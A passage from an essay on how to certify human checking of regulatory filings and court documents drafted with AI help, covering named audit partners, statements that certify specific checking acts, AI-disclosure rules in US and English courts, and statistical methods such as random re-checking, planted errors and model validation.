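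*What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) studied the first year of this rule. In a simple before-and-after comparison, two measures of audit quality improved, one got worse and fees rose. Since these changes might have happened anyway, the researchers also compared the affected companies with two groups, one that had already named its audit partners at annual shareholder meetings and one that had received its audit reports just before the rule took effect. In these comparisons, the only one of nine quality measures to show a significant effect was how promptly companies recognised bad news in their earnings. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the first group, but not significantly relative to the second.

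The US sample was large enough to make an effect as big as the British one unlikely. In Britain, Carcello and Li's measure of accruals fell by 0.041 relative to comparison companies, while Cunningham and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the US rule ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in the US rule's first year. But they relied on comparisons over time, which can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of other changes that year.

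The British and American results may differ because the rules differ. A British partner signs the report that investors read, while an American partner's name appears later on a form that few investors probably open. American partners also already faced more lawsuits and close supervision by the PCAOB, so naming them may have added little pressure. The difference could also come from method, because Carcello and Li had to use foreign companies for comparison, which can't account for anything else that changed only in Britain in 2009, during a financial crisis.

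The signature can't be the whole explanation, because the Netherlands also made partners sign, and Cunningham and colleagues report that a study there detected no substantial change in audit quality. That study, *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014), compared Dutch audits before and after the requirement, and also compared them with British audits.

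Most regulatory filings already name a signatory, so it would be more useful to name the people who did the checking, such as the medical writer who compared a study report with its tables. This would take very little effort, and investigators would know whom to ask. But listing names can become as routine as signing, as happened at the company that had up to ten undefined reviewers per document. Naming people can also have side effects. In an economic model by Deng, Kim and Ye, named audit partners cut their fees aggressively to advance their careers.

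### Certifying acts instead of beliefs

A checker could instead certify what they did, as the signatory of the FDA's Class III device certification does by claiming a "reasonable search". For the safety section of a clinical study report, the statement might read:

> I compared all 640 figures in this section with the final statistical tables of 2 November 2026. Daniel Osei, who took no part in the drafting, repeated the comparison for 100 figures chosen at random. We found and corrected nine errors. We also went through the table of serious side effects and confirmed that the section mentions every event in it. We confirmed that each cited article exists, but did not compare our descriptions of the articles with their text. A language model drafted this section. We did not use one to check it. The comparison log is in file 17.
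>
> Priya Mehta, medical writer

Suppose the section gives the wrong number of patients with jaundice and Mehta doesn't know it. She could honestly have signed "true to the best of my knowledge". Her actual statement is honest if she opened the right table and misread it, but a lie if she never opened the table. The log, or the document system's record of who opened the tables that week, could help show whether she opened it.

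Mehta also admits that nobody compared the descriptions of the articles with the articles' text. The regulator can learn from this where to look, which it never can from the usual wording. The official who signs the filing could attach Mehta's statement and certify having read it and looked at the log, instead of having to vouch for figures they had never seen.

At two minutes per figure and $60 an hour, the 740 comparisons would cost $1,480. Recording each one might take 15 seconds, which would add less than $200. The company's fear of admitting gaps may be a bigger obstacle than the expense. If the regulator punished every admission, companies would soon write vaguer statements.

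The wording could also become vaguer over time as busy teams copy last year's statement, with "all 640 figures" becoming "all key figures" and "nine errors" becoming "any errors". Requiring numbers that change from one document to the next would make copying harder, though people could still invent them.

Auditing offers some indirect evidence. Since 2013, auditors of larger listed companies in Britain have had to describe the main risks of error they identified and how they responded. *Impact of Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes on Audit Quality* found that audit quality improved significantly after the new requirements took effect, at no significant extra cost. But companies' audit committees had to report more at the same time, so the auditors' descriptions may not have caused the improvement.

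### Disclosing the use of AI

Some courts require lawyers to disclose AI use. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by a body that advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, quotes two American examples. Under a September 2024 local rule of the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, a brief prepared with generative AI must carry a disclosure of this on its first page. In May 2025 José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, ordered lawyers to identify the AI-generated passages, name the tool, explain how they used it, and certify that they had verified every citation.

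The Texas rule produces evidence of how a lawyer wrote a brief, but doesn't show that anyone checked it. Arteaga's requirement to verify citations does require checking, and it would be just as useful for a brief that a person wrote.

The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certificate on which lawyers would have stated either that they had used no generative AI, or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy and approved it (King & Spalding, *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use*, 2024). A lawyer who chose the first option would have certified nothing about checking, so the certificate would have missed cases like the Nebraska brief, which had two fictitious citations in a section that the lawyer said no generative AI had written.

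The court dropped the proposal in June 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won't Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024) reports that many lawyers had argued that existing rules already guard against false information. An article in the Texas Lawbook warned that the certificate might also lead to side disputes that hindered legitimate AI use. The Fifth Circuit's *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* reminded lawyers to check their filings carefully and added that "I used AI" would be no excuse. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, called the decision a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*.

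England is moving towards disclosure for evidence but not for legal argument. The Civil Justice Council's final report, published in October 2026, recommends different treatment for three kinds of document:

- Witnesses of fact would declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substantive content of their statements.
- Expert witnesses would declare any AI use that had generated or influenced the substance of their reports, in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence.
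- Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in their own pleadings and arguments. They would remain responsible for the accuracy of these documents, as they are now.

Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* also reports that the council rejected a general duty for lawyers to name their AI tools. The council had worried in its interim report that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software.

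The recommendations are not yet binding, because the committee that writes the civil courts' rules still has to act on them. But at least one judge has already given expert witnesses an instruction in line with the council's proposal, as *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports.

Lawyers told Law360 that the word "influenced" might cover even routine preparation and research. Legal Futures reported that, during the consultation, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers objected that AI may have generated the documents a witness relies on. A witness could then sign the declaration honestly even though it was false. The council responded in part by focusing on how AI affects the content rather than on which tool someone used, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

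The main objection to disclosing AI use in regulatory filings is that disclosure doesn't show whether a filing is accurate and may penalise candour. Suppose two drug companies submit equally accurate reports, both drafted by a model. One discloses this, and the regulator spends two extra weeks questioning it. That company then has good reason to understate the model's role next time, perhaps by saying it only "assisted with editing". If every company discloses AI use, the regulator no longer learns anything from the disclosure. Ticking a box takes almost no effort, but tracking which sentences came from a model through five rounds of editing could take a lot of work.

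Disclosing AI use still makes sense where the reader needs to know whose judgement a document contains, as in an expert's summary under Article 12 of the EU directive. The case for disclosure is also stronger within a company than to the regulator. A finance chief who must ask which passages a model drafted will at least find out, and the employee who answers has little reason to fear extra questions from the SEC.

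### Testing the reviewers

A company or regulator can also look for direct evidence of checking, or measure how well it works.

| Method | What the signatory would newly certify | Evidence afterwards | Main cost | How it could become routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source records for each claim | A named person compared every statement with its source | A log that links each statement to a table or page, with a name and time | Software, and some seconds per statement | Reviewers accept the links without opening them |
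| Random re-checking | The company can produce its checking record for any statement the regulator picks | Results for a random sample | About $200 per 100 statements | Inspectors keep choosing the same easy sections |
| Planted errors | Reviewers found a stated share of the planted errors | A list of the errors and which ones reviewers caught | Time to write, insert and remove them | Staff learn what planted errors look like |
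| Limits per signatory | The signatory approved no more than a set number of statements that day | Time stamps | More staff or slower work | Employers treat the limit as a quota |

Source records are only as reliable as their links. If the drafting model creates the links, it may connect a claim about patients over 75 to a table that covers everyone over 65, and the reviewer won't notice without reading the table's heading. The links also start from sentences in the document, so they can't show what the document leaves out. To catch omissions, the software would need to list results in the tables that no sentence mentions.

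Random re-checking is likely to find errors only when there are many. In a report with 2,000 statements, of which 20 are wrong, an inspector who re-checks 100 has about a 64% chance of finding at least one error. If only two are wrong, the chance is about 10%. A clean sample therefore doesn't show that anybody at the company checked the report, since the model may have been accurate. The inspector learns more by asking for the company's checking records for the same 100 statements. A missing record counts against the company even if the statement is correct, as it must if the penalty is for failing to check.

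Limits on how many statements a person can sign per day work best against impossible workloads, such as 500 tariff codes a day. At two minutes per statement, the limit for an eight-hour day would be 240. The limit has to apply to statements rather than documents, or a 10-page letter would count as much as a 10,000-page dossier. A limit also can't show that the signatory spent the time checking, since an employee could approve 240 tariff codes in ten minutes and spend the rest of the day on something else.

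### What 16 out of 20 shows

Planting errors lets a company measure directly how well reviewers detect them, because it knows how many there were to find. Airport security does the same by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

Suppose a company puts 20 errors into a copy of a draft report, and the reviewer finds 16. The best estimate of the detection rate is 80%, but 20 errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. A reviewer who catches only 60% of errors in the long run would still find 16 or more about 5% of the time.

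The result can also be used to estimate roughly how many real errors remain. If the reviewer found eight real errors in the same draft, and catches real and planted errors equally often, the draft probably contained about ten (8 ÷ 0.8), so about two remain. The ends of the interval give a range of about 0.5 to 6 remaining errors. The true uncertainty is wider, because chance also affected how many real errors the reviewer found.

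Planting more errors makes the estimated detection rate more precise. If reviewers found 160 of 200 planted errors across ten reports, the confidence interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%, which would be enough to judge a team's checking process over a year. Ranking individual reviewers on 20 errors each would still be unwise, since even a difference between 16 and 12 errors found could easily be chance.

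The weakest part of this method is the assumption that planted errors resemble real ones. Suppose 16 of the 20 were wrong figures and four were missing side effects, and the reviewer found 15 of the wrong figures but only one of the omissions. The overall rate is still 80%, but the reviewer caught 94% of the wrong figures and 25% of the omissions. With only four omissions, the company can't tell whether the 25% was bad luck.

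Planting errors also changes the task, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. A reviewer who finds 80% of the errors in a draft with 20 planted ones may do worse on a nearly clean draft. A company that plants errors in every draft avoids part of this problem, because its reviewers always have something to find, but it needs a reliable way to remove them. The safest method is to plant errors only in a review copy and transfer the reviewer's corrections to a clean version, so that a forgotten error can't reach the regulator.

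A manager who wants a good score can plant obvious mistakes, such as a patient aged 412. It would be better for someone outside the team to write the errors, preferably from a list of real ones the company found too late.

### Vouching for the system instead of each document

All of these methods rely on a person to check individual documents. A company could instead test its drafting system thoroughly, sample the output, and have someone vouch for the results.

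English courts already accept something similar in document review, where each side in a lawsuit searches its files for documents it must give the other. A court approved using software to help with this in 2016. The Civil Justice Council notes that lawyers using newer AI tools test and validate the system, but may not need to take part in the final search. It knew of no dispute over this that had needed a court to intervene, though it called its evidence anecdotal.

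A drug company's head of quality might certify that a particular version of the model made no errors in 3,000 statements from past reports, that nobody had changed the model since, and that a sample from the current report also contained no errors. The test results, version history and samples would remain as evidence.

Checking a sample of statements could be much cheaper than checking all of them. Suppose a company produces 20 reports a year, each with 2,000 statements. At $2 per check, a full human check costs $80,000 a year. A test on 3,000 statements costs $6,000, and if it finds no errors, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate on similar statements is below 0.1%. If the company repeats the test after each of four model updates and samples 100 statements from every report, the annual cost is $34,000, including the first test.

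But an error rate just below 0.1% would still leave an average of nearly two wrong statements in each report. If people checked every statement and caught 80% of the errors, about 0.4 per report would remain. Two wrong doses in a study report could matter a great deal, while missing two relevant emails among a million in document review may not. In document review, the other side can also challenge the search if it suspects a gap.

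Validation can also become less reliable over time if a company keeps using the same 3,000 statements until its staff have adjusted the model's instructions to suit them. Ordinary sampling is also likely to miss a rare error with serious consequences.

Existing certifications would limit how many statements a company could leave unchecked. For example, the signer of Form 356h certifies that the data "have been reviewed", and it is unclear whether that is true if nobody has looked at 1,900 of a filing's 2,000 statements.

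Validation suits figures that a model copies from tables, because each figure has a right answer to count errors against and human reviewers find the work tedious. A judgement such as "the liver findings are not a cause for concern" has no comparable error rate, so the regulator still needs to know who made it and which results they looked at.
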